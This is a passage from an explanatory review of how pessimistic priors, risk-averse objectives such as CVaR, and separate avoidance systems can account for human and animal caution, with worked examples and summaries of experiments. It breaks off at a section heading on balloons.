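# Computational models of human caution: pessimistic priors, risk-averse objectives and avoidance systems

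## What does human caution look like, and what are the three explanations of it?

In the study of decision-making, caution is the tendency to hold back from something that might do harm. Much of it needs no special explanation, since avoiding real danger benefits people and animals. It is harder to explain why they sometimes hold back when going ahead would be better on average, or keep avoiding something after the danger has passed. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of this behaviour, partly to understand anxiety disorders and partly to design artificial agents that can learn without doing damage.

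The models explain caution in three ways. An agent may expect harm before it has any evidence, which modellers call a pessimistic prior. It may judge the odds correctly but give bad outcomes extra weight, which makes its objective risk-averse. Or a separate avoidance system may hold it back regardless of what it calculates. Some of the most detailed model-fitting has used mice, and findings about how a mouse behaves near a strange object may not apply to a person considering a bet.

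### The behaviour

People slow down when they have something to lose. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, had volunteers play a computer game in which they left a safe square to collect tokens while a predator slept nearby. When they did go, they set off later if the predator was more likely to wake or if they had more tokens to lose. Sporrer, Melinscak and Bach (2026), in *Human approach-avoidance conflict behaviour relates to transdiagnostic psychiatric symptom dimensions*, found the same pattern in 1,005 people online. Waiting does not raise the players' earnings, because the predator is equally likely to wake at any moment and the tokens disappear in the meantime. Behavioural inhibition is the psychological term for delaying or suppressing an action when reward and threat are both present.

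When an unfamiliar object appears in an arena that mice know, they show caution by approaching it, staying briefly, retreating and coming back. Shen et al. model these visits in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* and compare them with the way toddlers venture out from a caregiver's leg and return to it. All the mice begin in a guarded posture, nose forward and tail behind, which some soon drop and others never do. There is some evidence that people and rodents behave similarly here. In *Thigmotaxis in a virtual human open field test*, Gromer, Kiser and Pauli (2021) put people into a virtual version of a standard rodent anxiety test and found behaviour strongly similar to that of animals.

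An animal that approaches something boldly may still be afraid of it, though. According to *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, hungry mice approach a new object no more often than sated ones, but they spend longer with it and guard themselves less. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* concludes more generally that avoidance of the new (neophobia) depends on motivation as well as fear. To infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour, we therefore have to allow for how much it wanted what was on offer.

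Many people also refuse bets that would pay more on average than a sure amount. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of Americans either a sure $5.90 or an even chance of $15, which is worth $7.50 on average. Only 39% took the gamble. Where a bet can also lose money, economists measure loss aversion, the weight a person gives a loss relative to an equal gain. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) puts the average at 1.955 across 607 published estimates, so a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain. Loss aversion is less universal than textbooks suggest. About half of the Americans Chapman and colleagues surveyed were loss tolerant, meaning they would accept some bets that lose on average, and 60% took an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. A model of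 human caution therefore has to account for people who show very little of it.

Finally, avoidance can outlast the danger. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, taught volunteers to click a button that cancelled an electric shock. They then took the button away and stopped the shocks until the volunteers' fear died down. When they brought the button back, the volunteers started clicking it again. Clicking had no downside, so it was hardly irrational to continue as a precaution. But *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* describes healthy people who kept avoiding pain even when doing so had a downside, and *The CogLearn Toolkit for Unity* reports that some avoidance remained in virtual reality after a warning cue had stopped predicting harm.

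People may keep avoiding something after the danger has gone, partly because they stay away so consistently that they never get evidence that it is safe. Modellers call this self-censoring.

### The terms

Most of the models describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action leads from one state to another. In a drive to work, for example, the junctions are states, the turns are actions, and each minute lost is a negative reward. The chance of hitting a traffic jam is part of the transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

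The agent tries to collect a large return, the sum of its rewards minus its costs over time. Later rewards usually count for less. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review that connects engineering with neuroscience, give the usual definition:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.81. Judged by its return, a trip to an untried café can be sensible even if lunch will probably disappoint, because a good café would improve many later lunches. An agent that maximises only the average return is risk-neutral.

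A prior is a probability distribution that represents what an agent believes before it has evidence. A traveller who has never eaten street food in a city still has some idea of how likely it is to make her ill. That probability, the chance of harm at a given step or visit, is called the hazard. Her prior is pessimistic if she expects the hazard to be high, and inflexible if many good meals would barely change her mind.

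She may be unsure for two different reasons. Someone at the edge of a frozen pond does not know whether the ice will hold, but could drill through it and measure its thickness. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, so evidence reduces it. Someone who bets on a fair die knows every probability but still cannot tell what the next roll will be. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance itself, so no amount of study removes it.

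The remaining two terms, instrumental and Pavlovian, describe how actions are controlled. A patient who holds out her arm for a vaccination is taking an instrumental action, which she chooses for its consequences. She wants the protection, and she would stop if she learned that the vaccine did not work. Her flinch is a Pavlovian response, triggered because the needle predicts pain, whether or not flinching helps. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, explain that Pavlovian learning stores a value for each situation, while instrumental learning stores one for each action in that situation. Pavlovian learning requires storing fewer values, because a bad situation is enough to trigger a defence. It goes wrong when the defence does not suit the situation, as when someone freezes but needs to move.

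### An unfamiliar box

One small example can carry all three explanations. An agent comes across an unfamiliar box. If the box is harmless, opening it pays 1. If it is harmful, opening it costs 20. Walking away pays nothing. With p as the probability of harm, the expected value of opening is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p

which is positive only if p is below 1/21, or about 0.048. Suppose that in fact 3 boxes in 100 are harmful. Opening is then worth 0.37 on average, and a risk-neutral agent that knew the odds would open.

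The loss of 20 has to include all the consequences of the harm. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows that, close to an irreversible failure, even a risk-neutral agent behaves as though it were loss-averse, because a loss there also takes away its chance to earn more later. If a harmful box would end the agent's career, the 20 should include the rewards it could no longer collect. Otherwise, a choice that simply maximizes expected reward will look timid.

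Suppose three agents all refuse to open this box. The first, a pessimist, believes that p is 0.2, which makes opening the box worth 1 − 4.2 = −3.2. Refusing is correct given that belief, but the belief is wrong. Whether it is also unreasonable depends on where the agent got it, since 0.2 would have been a good guess in a place full of dangerous boxes.

The risk-averse agent accepts that p is 0.03 but counts the loss double, roughly as the average participant in loss-aversion studies does. It calculates 0.97 − 1.2 = −0.23 and walks away. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes, has a similar effect: an agent that considers only the worse half of outcomes treats a 3% chance of harm as if it were 6%. Risk aversion in this form resembles pessimism, and the two can be very hard to tell apart from behavior alone.

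The agent with a separate avoidance system also puts p at 0.03 and gives the loss no extra weight. It calculates that opening is worth 0.37 but still doesn't open. The models that Yamamori and Robinson review add the situation's threat value, multiplied by a weight, to the action's calculated value. Here, adding −0.5 would be enough to make the total negative. The difference matters to clinicians. Mahajan and Seymour ask whether an over-avoidant patient's goal has itself gone wrong or whether a crude rule of thumb is interfering with a normal goal, and the two would presumably call for different treatments. One person could have a pessimistic prior, a risk-averse objective and an overactive avoidance system all at once.

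Standard methods of exploration do the opposite and favour the unknown. Many follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, under which the agent assumes that an untried option is as good as the evidence allows, tries it, and then corrects its estimate. This works well when the agent will meet the same thing often. Suppose that a hundred boxes of one make lie ahead, either all harmless or all harmful. Opening the first leads to a total gain of 100 if the make is harmless and a loss of 20 if it is not, so opening it is worthwhile unless the probability of harm exceeds 100/120, or about 83%. But this calculation assumes that the agent can lose 20 and carry on. The optimistic algorithm in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) has a guarantee only for MDPs in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so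 that no mistake is final. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory relies on a similar assumption. Without it, exploration can be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent certain to become optimal in the long run has to keep trying everything, unless its environment gives near-maximal reward forever. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes something the agent can no longer bring about.

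### Three situations that separate the accounts

All three agents leave the box shut, so a single refusal cannot show which of them one is looking at. Changing the situation can.

Suppose the agents see inside thousands of boxes and none is harmful. The pessimist's estimate of p falls, quickly if its prior is flexible and very slowly if it is not, and the pessimist starts opening boxes once the estimate is below 1/21. The risk-averse agent also starts opening boxes, because there is no bad outcome left for it to overweight. After learning, these two agents behave differently only if some danger remains. If experience teaches both that 3 boxes in 100 are harmful, the former pessimist opens boxes and the risk-averse agent still refuses. A key difference, according to Shen et al., is that risk aversion continues to affect behaviour after learning has finished.

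With a separate avoidance system, whether caution fades depends on the weight of the system's pull. In one model that Mahajan and Seymour describe, the weight falls as outcomes become predictable, and caution fades much as the pessimist's does. If the weight doesn't fall, the agent will agree that the boxes are safe and still not touch them, which neither of the other accounts predicts. However, a self-censoring pessimist that never opens a box has no safe experience to learn from, so it looks just as stubborn until somebody opens a few boxes in front of it.

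We could instead tell the agents the odds, using a label on the lid that gives the chance of harm as 3 in 100 and that each agent has good reason to trust. The label removes the epistemic uncertainty but leaves the aleatoric uncertainty. The pessimistic prior no longer affects the decision, so the pessimist opens the box. The risk-averse agent still refuses because, as Shen et al. point out, CVaR acts on both kinds of uncertainty, while a prior acts only on the epistemic kind. The avoidance system responds to the box's appearance, so if the box resembles one that once did harm, the urge to avoid it may persist despite the label. Trust matters a great deal with human subjects, because a person who doubts the label has a prior about labels, through which pessimism can again affect the choice.

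The last change penalizes hesitation by shrinking the prize by 0.1 every second while the hazard stays at 0.03. Opening the box immediately is worth 0.37 on average, but opening it after four seconds is worth slightly less than zero. An agent that acts on its calculations should open the box immediately or leave, however pessimistic its beliefs or however unevenly it weights outcomes, because it gains nothing by waiting. An agent with a separate avoidance system may wait anyway, and so lose the reward it had correctly calculated it could earn.

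Bach found a loophole in this test. An agent may calculate that it should wait if it believes, even wrongly, that danger fades faster than the reward does, as it would if a predator tended to lose interest after a while. Hesitation that loses reward is therefore evidence for a separate avoidance system only where the agent does not expect waiting to make it safer. Increasing the loss from waiting also helps to distinguish calculation from reflex, because a calculated delay should shrink much more than a reflexive one.

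## How does a pessimistic prior produce caution?

A pessimistic agent should stop refusing the unfamiliar box once it has seen enough safe ones. Whether it does depends on how much evidence it needs and whether it seeks any.

### Beliefs as counts

Suppose many boxes of one kind lie ahead. A fixed fraction p of them is harmful, and the agent does not know p. Modellers usually write its belief about p as a Beta distribution, which has a density proportional to

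p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b work as counts of harmful and harmless visits. An agent with a Beta(1, 9) prior behaves as if it had already opened ten boxes and found one harmful, so it estimates the hazard at a/(a + b) = 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by p after a harmful visit and by 1 − p after a harmless one, which adds 1 to a or b, respectively.

Opening a box still yields a reward of 1 or a loss of 20, so an agent that looks only one visit ahead opens when its estimate of the hazard is below 1/21. In terms of counts, b must be more than 20 times a. The Beta(1, 9) agent estimates the hazard at 0.1, so it values opening at 1 − 2.1 = −1.1 and refuses. An agent with a Beta(10, 90) prior has the same estimate, so it also values opening at −1.1 and refuses.

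The two agents differ in how much evidence they need to change their behaviour. If somebody opens safe boxes in front of them, the first agent becomes willing to open one after 12, when its counts are 1 harmful and 21 safe. The second needs 111, which takes its counts to 10 and 201. Both priors have a mean of 0.1, but the first is wider, with a standard deviation of 0.09 rather than 0.03. Shen et al. use the same contrast between flexible and inflexible priors to describe bold and timid mice. After a harmful box, either agent would need 20 more safe ones to make up for it.

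When the flexible and inflexible agents are left to themselves and look only one visit ahead, self-censoring stops both from making their safe visits.

### What information is worth

An agent that plans further also counts what it could gain from later boxes if they turn out safer than it thinks. To allow for this, modellers make the agent's belief part of the state, which turns the problem into a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). For the boxes, the state consists of the counts a and b and the number n of boxes still to come. Write m for the estimate a/(a + b), and V for the best total the agent can expect from a given state. Its two options are then worth

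open: (1 − m) × [1 + V(a, b + 1, n − 1)] + m × [−20 + V(a + 1, b, n − 1)]

refuse: V(a, b, n − 1)

The counts change only when the agent opens, not when it refuses. If they never changed, the choice would reduce to the one-visit calculation. The value of information is the extra value of being able to act on the new counts. It is never negative for an agent that maximises its average return, because such an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

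A simple plan, in which the agent opens every box until one does harm and then stops for good, shows how large this value can be. Under the Beta(1, 9) prior, the chance that the first k boxes are all safe is 9/(9 + k). With 100 boxes ahead, the agent can expect about 22 safe openings before it stops. It also has a 92% chance of meeting a harmful box, which gives an expected loss of 18.3. Its expected net gain is a little under 4, so it should start opening boxes even though it will very likely be harmed. The gain comes from the possibility that p is very small, in which case the run of safe boxes will be long. This plan has a positive expected gain from 55 boxes upward, and a cleverer plan that sometimes resumes after a harm would have one with slightly fewer boxes.

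The same plan doesn't help the Beta(10, 90) agent. Even if the boxes never ran out, it would expect only 10 safe boxes before the first harmful one, so it would expect to gain 10 and lose 20. It is already fairly sure of p, so it has little to learn. Exploration could be worthwhile only if the agent continued for much longer and accepted several harms.

A pessimistic prior produces lasting caution most easily when it is also inflexible, or when the agent has few chances left to use what it learns.

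### Optimal learners who end up afraid

A long horizon reduces self-censoring but does not eliminate it. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2018) models a population of foxes that plan ahead perfectly. Each fox comes across a series of burrows. It gains 1 if it digs up a rabbit, loses 1 if it digs up a badger, and gets 0 if it walks past. In a good environment a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The two environments are equally common and the foxes know this, so their prior is correct. At each step they have a 5% chance of dying from some other cause, so a reward counts for 0.95 as much with each step of delay.

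Let q be a fox's probability that its environment is bad. Digging is worth 0.5 − q on average, and q starts at 0.5, so the first dig is worth zero on average. If the first burrow holds a badger, q rises to 0.75 and the next dig loses 0.25 on average. The fox digs anyway, because a rabbit would bring q back to 0.5 and might lead to a lifetime of rabbits. But once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, q reaches 0.9. The next dig would then lose 0.4 on average, while the chance to learn from it is worth only about 0.3. The fox stops digging permanently, because without digging it learns nothing that could change q.

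In a good environment, the chance that badgers ever get two ahead is (1/3)², or one in nine. Accordingly, Meacham and Bergstrom found that after 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good environments wrongly thought their environment was probably bad. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad environments made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too confident keeps digging and soon learns that its environment is bad. Meacham and Bergstrom also varied how common badgers were, and in over 93% of the combinations they tried, foxes in good environments were wrong more often than foxes in bad ones.

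Natural selection would not favour a slightly more optimistic fox, because the foxes already follow the rule with the highest average payoff. A more optimistic fox would lose more to badgers than it gained in rabbits. The frightened foxes are behaving rationally, and their pessimism comes from bad luck early on rather than from birth.

Meacham and Bergstrom then let the foxes listen at each burrow before deciding whether to dig. Badgers now occupy one burrow in five in every environment, but they are much louder than rabbits in good environments and only a little louder in bad ones. Digging up a badger has a payoff of −19. A fox still learns most by digging, but it also learns a little from the sounds, so it can no longer get stuck forever with a wrong belief. The asymmetry is smaller but remains. After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good environments are wrongly pessimistic, while 4.5% of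 those in bad environments are wrongly optimistic. A fox can become too fearful without meeting a badger if the noises it happens to hear resemble those of a bad environment.

The model also gives a reason for exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear under guidance. If the frightened fox were made to dig, it would probably find a rabbit. In the version without sounds, one rabbit lowers q from 0.9 to 0.75, which is enough for the fox to keep digging by itself. Human anxiety is often harder to correct. As Meacham and Bergstrom acknowledge, fear of badgers does not attract badgers, but anxiety about exams may cause a student to fail them.

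### Learning traps in people

In research on organisations, Denrell and March (2001) had already named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after the burn that teaches someone to avoid a stove. A learner that drops whatever seems bad will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying those options, but not its underestimates. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, they proposed this effect as an alternative to explaining caution by traits such as risk aversion. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that sample a disliked option less often instead of dropping it.

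Rich and Gureckis (2015) report in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that the effect has proved surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single risky option. They produced a similar effect by giving people many options that shared features. Their 101 adult volunteers played beekeepers who met 16 varieties of cartoon bee, four times each, and chose whether to harvest honey. Harvesting from a friendly variety earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one lost 10. Only bees with a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and a striped body, were dangerous. It is easy to learn only part of this rule. Someone stung by a striped, two-legged bee may decide to avoid all striped bees, and will then never discover that those with six legs are friendly.

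One group saw a hive's outcome only when they harvested it, while the other also learned what they had missed when they stayed away. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly on 71.5% of trials and the second on 81.5%. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule better. On average, the first group estimated that 35.8% of hives held dangerous bees and the second estimated 28.2%, while the true figure was 25%. The difference between the groups' estimates was only marginally significant. It is less clear whether the first group earned less, since the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

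Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories, in which attention shifts towards the features that seem most useful. The simulated learner fell into the trap when it saw only the outcomes of its own harvests, but escaped when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials. The trap therefore arose because the learner's own avoidance determined which information was missing, rather than because it had too little information overall.

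Misleading early losses seem to push people into learning traps, but starting with good experiences does not reliably prevent them. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 456 adults gained 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and lost 3 for approaching a dangerous one. The trap was to judge the bees by a single feature. When the bees came in random order, 5.3% of players with full feedback fell into it, compared with 21.3% of those who got feedback only after approaching. With the same limited feedback, the figure rose to 42.7% when the early bees were arranged so that a single feature seemed to predict the loss. It was 28.9% when players saw every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one, which was no improvement on random order.

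Most other remedies don't work either. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a learning trap as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. They report that people fell into this one despite attempts to prevent it by making each bee more distinctive, adding chance to the outcomes and hiding some of the features.

Young children do better, but a difference in prior beliefs may not be the reason. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, gave people four types of wooden block to put on a machine. Three types, called zaffs, won a sticker or star, and the fourth lost two. In one of the studies, 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults had to say whether they thought each of the first four blocks was a zaff before seeing the outcome. The children's guesses did not differ detectably from the adults'. But when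 they expected a block to lose them stickers or stars, four- and five-year-olds tried it anyway about 76% of the time, six- and seven-year-olds 28%, and adults 6%. The younger children learned the true rule far more often than the adults did, but finished with fewer stickers than the adults had stars (8.75 against 11.16).

Liquin and Gopnik then chose which blocks each person saw tested, instead of letting people choose for themselves. Some people saw the broad evidence that children tend to collect, and others saw the narrower evidence that adults tend to collect. With the broad evidence, 59% of four- and five-year-olds and 43% of adults found the right rule. With the narrow evidence, 16% of the children and 6% of the adults did. They conclude that children and adults draw similar inferences and differ mainly in how willing they are to give something up to get information.

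This is good evidence against the idea that adults simply expect worse outcomes, but it does not rule out a difference in priors. The Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) agents would also give identical guesses, yet only the Beta(1, 9) agent has much reason to explore. Liquin and Gopnik raise the possibility that children were giving a best guess while adults were stating a firm conviction. A player who tries a new type of block loses 2 if it is not a zaff. If it is, the player gains 1 at once and can gain 3 more from later blocks of that type, so trying is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a zaff is above one in three. Adults who stayed away were either fairly sure of a loss or not counting what they could earn later, but the study did not ask them how sure they were.

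### Choosing above a safety threshold

In these games a loss is a setback, but Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016), in *Better safe than sorry*, studied a game in which one bad result ended the round. They asked 61 adults to pick numbers between 0 and 10, each of which gave a score set by a hidden curve plus some random noise. Participants tried to collect the highest total they could in ten picks. A bad result was any score below a red line, and on average half of the available numbers gave scores below it. Everyone began with one number known to be safe.

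To model what people believed about the curve, Schulz and colleagues used a Gaussian process. This is a prior over whole curves, much as a Beta distribution is a prior over a single probability, and here it embodies the assumption that nearby numbers give similar scores. After some picks, it gives every number x an expected score m(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near numbers already tried and grows with distance from them. The algorithm they compared people with counts a number as safe only if

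m(x) − 3σ(x) ≥ the threshold

so that even a very unlucky guess about the curve would leave the score above the line. Among the safe numbers it picks out "maximisers", which might give the best score, and "expanders", which might show that further numbers are safe too. An agent that follows the algorithm explores, but only outwards from what it already trusts.

People followed the first half of this procedure. They favoured numbers that were safe and numbers that might be the best about equally (coefficients of 1.57 and 1.72 in a statistical model of their choices). Whether a number would expand the safe set made almost no difference (0.12), and people stayed close to where they started.

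In a second experiment, 62 adults chose points on a two-dimensional grid, and the threshold applied in only half of the rounds. They put even more weight on safety when it applied (2.11), but still a good deal when it did not (1.35), and again showed no interest in expanding the safe set. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people had come to regard scores below the threshold as bad in general. Another explanation is that a point very likely to score above the threshold also has a good expected score, so someone who just wanted a decent total would favour it with or without a threshold.

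The caution in this algorithm comes from its decision rule. The prior over curves need not be pessimistic, but subtracting three times the uncertainty treats unfamiliar options as dangerous. This effect fades with evidence, as it does with a flexible pessimistic prior. Without the one safe number given at the start, the agent would often find no option safe enough to try. Schulz and colleagues mention both risk aversion and the shortness of the task as possible reasons why people ignored the expanders. With only ten picks, people have little time to benefit from what they discover.

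### Is the pessimism there from the start?

Most of these results can occur without a pessimistic prior. An early loss, a tendency to generalise from it, and a lack of information about avoided options are enough to produce lasting avoidance. The foxes' prior was exactly right, and the simulated beekeeper escaped its trap once its feedback no longer depended on its choices.

If people start with a pessimistic prior, they should also hold back before anything has gone wrong. In these games they mostly did not. In the first 16 trials, the beekeepers who could learn only by harvesting did so more than those who got full feedback, as we would expect if they valued information. In Liquin and Gopnik's study, 93% of adults tried the first block.

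Avoidance after losses does not explain everything either. Only 29% of those adults tried the second block, although nearly all had just won and none had yet lost anything. The second block differed from the first in both colour and pattern, and the players knew that some blocks were bad. They seem to have reasoned that if the first kind was good, the one that looked nothing like it was probably bad. If so, they expected harm without having experienced any, though this expectation was much narrower than a general belief that new things are dangerous.

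These results are weak evidence that pessimistic priors are rare outside the laboratory, because the players stood to lose only two stars and had never met a zaff before. Someone who refuses to board a plane brings years of experience and hearsay to the decision. A belief formed by bad luck last year is also this year's prior. If a frightened fox moved to a new valley and kept its q of 0.9, an observer who had not seen it grow up would think it had been born pessimistic.

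An observer can still measure how much evidence it takes to change the belief. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues had 174 adults play the bee game, and 32% fell into the one-feature trap. The trapped players then watched another player's choices for 32 trials without seeing any outcomes. Of those who watched someone use the same faulty rule they were using, 93% kept it. Nearly 40% of those who watched someone use the correct rule went on to find it themselves, by approaching bees they had been avoiding. An agent with something like a Beta(10, 90) prior would hardly have changed its belief on so little evidence. These players' belief was wrong but fairly flexible, and they had no reason of their own to test it.

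## How does a risk-averse objective such as CVaR produce caution?

Suppose a trustworthy label on the unfamiliar box gives the chance of harm as 1 in 40. Opening the box still leads to a gain of 1 or a loss of 20, so it is worth 0.475 on average. An agent with a risk-averse objective may refuse anyway, because it isn't trying to maximise the average.

### The worst fraction of outcomes

For a return Z that varies continuously, CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, is

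CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ q_α]

where E stands for the average and q_α is the value that Z falls below with probability α. At α = 0.1, the agent averages the worst tenth of outcomes and ignores the rest.

The box has only two outcomes, so no single value cuts off exactly the worst half of them. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, give a more general formula that covers such cases:

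CVaR_α(Z) = max over ν of { ν − (1/α) × E[max(ν − Z, 0)] }

Here ν is a benchmark, and the expectation is the average amount by which Z falls short of it. For the box, the best benchmark is 1 as long as α is at least p, the probability of harm. Only a harmful box falls short of 1, and it does so by 21, which gives

CVaR = 1 − 21p/α

With p at 0.025, opening the box is worth 0.475 at α = 1, −0.05 at α = 0.5 and −1.1 at α = 0.25. The −0.05 is the average over the worst 500 of 1,000 such boxes, which include all 25 harmful ones and 475 harmless ones, for a total of −500 + 475 = −25. Walking away is worth 0 whatever α is, so the agent opens the box only if its α is above 0.525. The agent knows the odds exactly, but it acts as a risk-neutral agent would if the probability of harm were p/α.

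As α approaches zero, the agent refuses any box that could do harm. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, note that a self-driving car whose only aim was to never crash would never leave the garage.

When α is below 1, CVaR also ignores how good the best outcomes are. Suppose that half of the harmless boxes paid 1,000 instead of 1. Opening a box would then be worth about 487 on average, but an agent with α = 0.25 would still value it at −1.1, because none of the large prizes fall in the worst quarter of outcomes. An agent can avoid this by maximising a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels of α, including α = 1. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this wider family of objectives for robots.

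### Why not penalise variance?

An older way to make an agent cautious is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average return. Mahajan and Seymour point out that this penalises uncertainty about good outcomes as much as uncertainty about bad ones. For example, a second box could work like a lottery ticket, losing 0.05 in 39 cases out of 40 and gaining 20.95 in the other. It has the same average and variance as the labelled box, so an agent that penalises variance has no preference between them. At α = 0.25, however, CVaR is −1.1 for the labelled box, which might do harm, and −0.05 for the lottery ticket.

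A variance penalty can even make an agent choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Majumdar and Pavone compare two ways of controlling a robot under four equally likely conditions. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four conditions, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second has a higher average cost, but its costs vary less. Adding the variance to the average cost gives 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so the robot picks the second. CVaR never ranks the second above the first, because lowering a plan's cost in one condition never raises its CVaR.

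Value at risk, the quantile q_α itself, does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. At α = 0.05 the labelled box has a value at risk of 1, because harm is rarer than 5%, and the figure would be the same if a harmful box meant a loss of 20 million. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

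### Three ways to plan ahead

CVaR becomes more complicated when an agent makes several choices in a row, because the worst half of outcomes today may not be the worst half tomorrow. Gagne and Dayan distinguish three versions. A precommitted agent judges the whole return from the starting point and sticks to that judgement:

CVaR_α[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

A nested agent works backwards from the end and applies CVaR again at each step:

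CVaR_α[R₀ + γCVaR_α[R₁ + γCVaR_α[R₂ + …]]]

A fixed agent also starts afresh at each step, but it applies CVaR with the same α each time to the whole distribution of future returns.

Suppose a coin toss comes before the labelled box. If the coin lands heads, the agent wins 10 and the task ends. If it lands tails, the agent wins nothing and goes on to the box. All three agents have α = 0.5.

Before the toss, the fixed agent's worst half of outcomes is everything that could follow tails. Those outcomes average 0.475 if it plans to open the box and 0 if it plans to refuse, so it plans to open. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent considers the worst half of the remaining outcomes. These average −0.05 if it opens the box, so it refuses. It abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing new about the box. Gagne and Dayan explain that the fixed version can be inconsistent in this way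 because the set of worst outcomes changes from one stage to the next.

The precommitted agent makes the same plan and keeps to it. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent is already in the worst half of its original prospects, so it takes every possible later outcome into account. Its α has in effect risen to 1, and it opens the box. After good luck, α falls and the agent becomes more cautious. Gagne and Dayan describe this as the reverse of the "house money" effect, in which gamblers take more risks after a win.

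The nested agent values opening the box at −0.05, so it plans from the start to refuse and then does refuse. Like the precommitted agent, it is time-consistent, meaning its later choices follow its earlier plan.

Both forms of consistency have drawbacks. The precommitted agent's choice at the box depends on a coin toss that no longer has any bearing on what the box contains. Judging only from the start can also lead an agent to reject a plan that it would accept in every situation that could follow, and Majumdar and Pavone give an example at α = 2/3. They favour nesting for robots, but admit that a nested value is hard to interpret. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a paper on planning routes for planetary rovers, raises the same objection, that it is unclear how much risk aversion many layers of CVaR add up to.

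### How caution builds up

A nested CVaR agent can value a series of gambles much lower than a precommitted one does. Gagne and Dayan consider a series of four gambles, each of which wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.15, a single gamble has a CVaR of −0.33. A nested agent applies CVaR at each stage and adds up the results, so wins on some gambles can't offset losses on others, and it values the series at −1.33. A precommitted agent applies CVaR to the total and values the series at +1.25, because wins usually outnumber losses even in the worst 15% of cases.

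If people plan this way, some extreme caution could come from splitting a problem into many steps and judging each one unfavourably. Gagne and Dayan predict that encouraging people to view the steps as a whole would make them less cautious.

They also simulated agents crossing a grid with a lava pit along the bottom edge, where a random slip could send them into the lava. The nested agent went straight up to the top, across, and down to the goal. With the same α, the precommitted agent took a riskier route at first, but after passing the early danger it kept further from the lava. The fixed agent was less cautious than the nested one and did not become more careful towards the end.

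The precommitted route may not be exactly the best one, because Gagne and Dayan found it with a version of a popular method that can miss the best plan. The method treats α as part of the state and plans backwards. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it can fail however finely it divides α. It correctly calculates the CVaR of a given plan, but when it searches for a better plan, it chooses each action as if the agent already knew which α would apply there. That α actually depends on the whole plan. Methods that track the reward collected so far avoid the error. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to a gap between the plan's calculated and actual CVaR. They also give a problem in which no single policy is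 best for every starting α.

A nested agent can be less cautious than a precommitted one. Suppose an agent receives a prize of 1 if it survives three steps, each with a 5% hazard, so its chance of success is 0.857. With α = 0.1, a nested agent treats the hazard as 50% at each step and values the prize at 0.5³ = 0.125. A precommitted agent with the same α considers only the worst 10% of outcomes. The chance of failing at some step is about 14%, so those outcomes are all failures and the agent values the prize at zero. At α = 0.3, the nested value is 0.58 and the precommitted value is 0.52.

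The order reverses because one failure now ends everything, so later good luck can't make up for it. The precommitted agent multiplies the probability of every failure by 1/α. The nested agent does this only for failure at the first step and gives later failures less weight, because exaggerating the early hazard lowers the probability it assigns to reaching the later steps.

### Balloons

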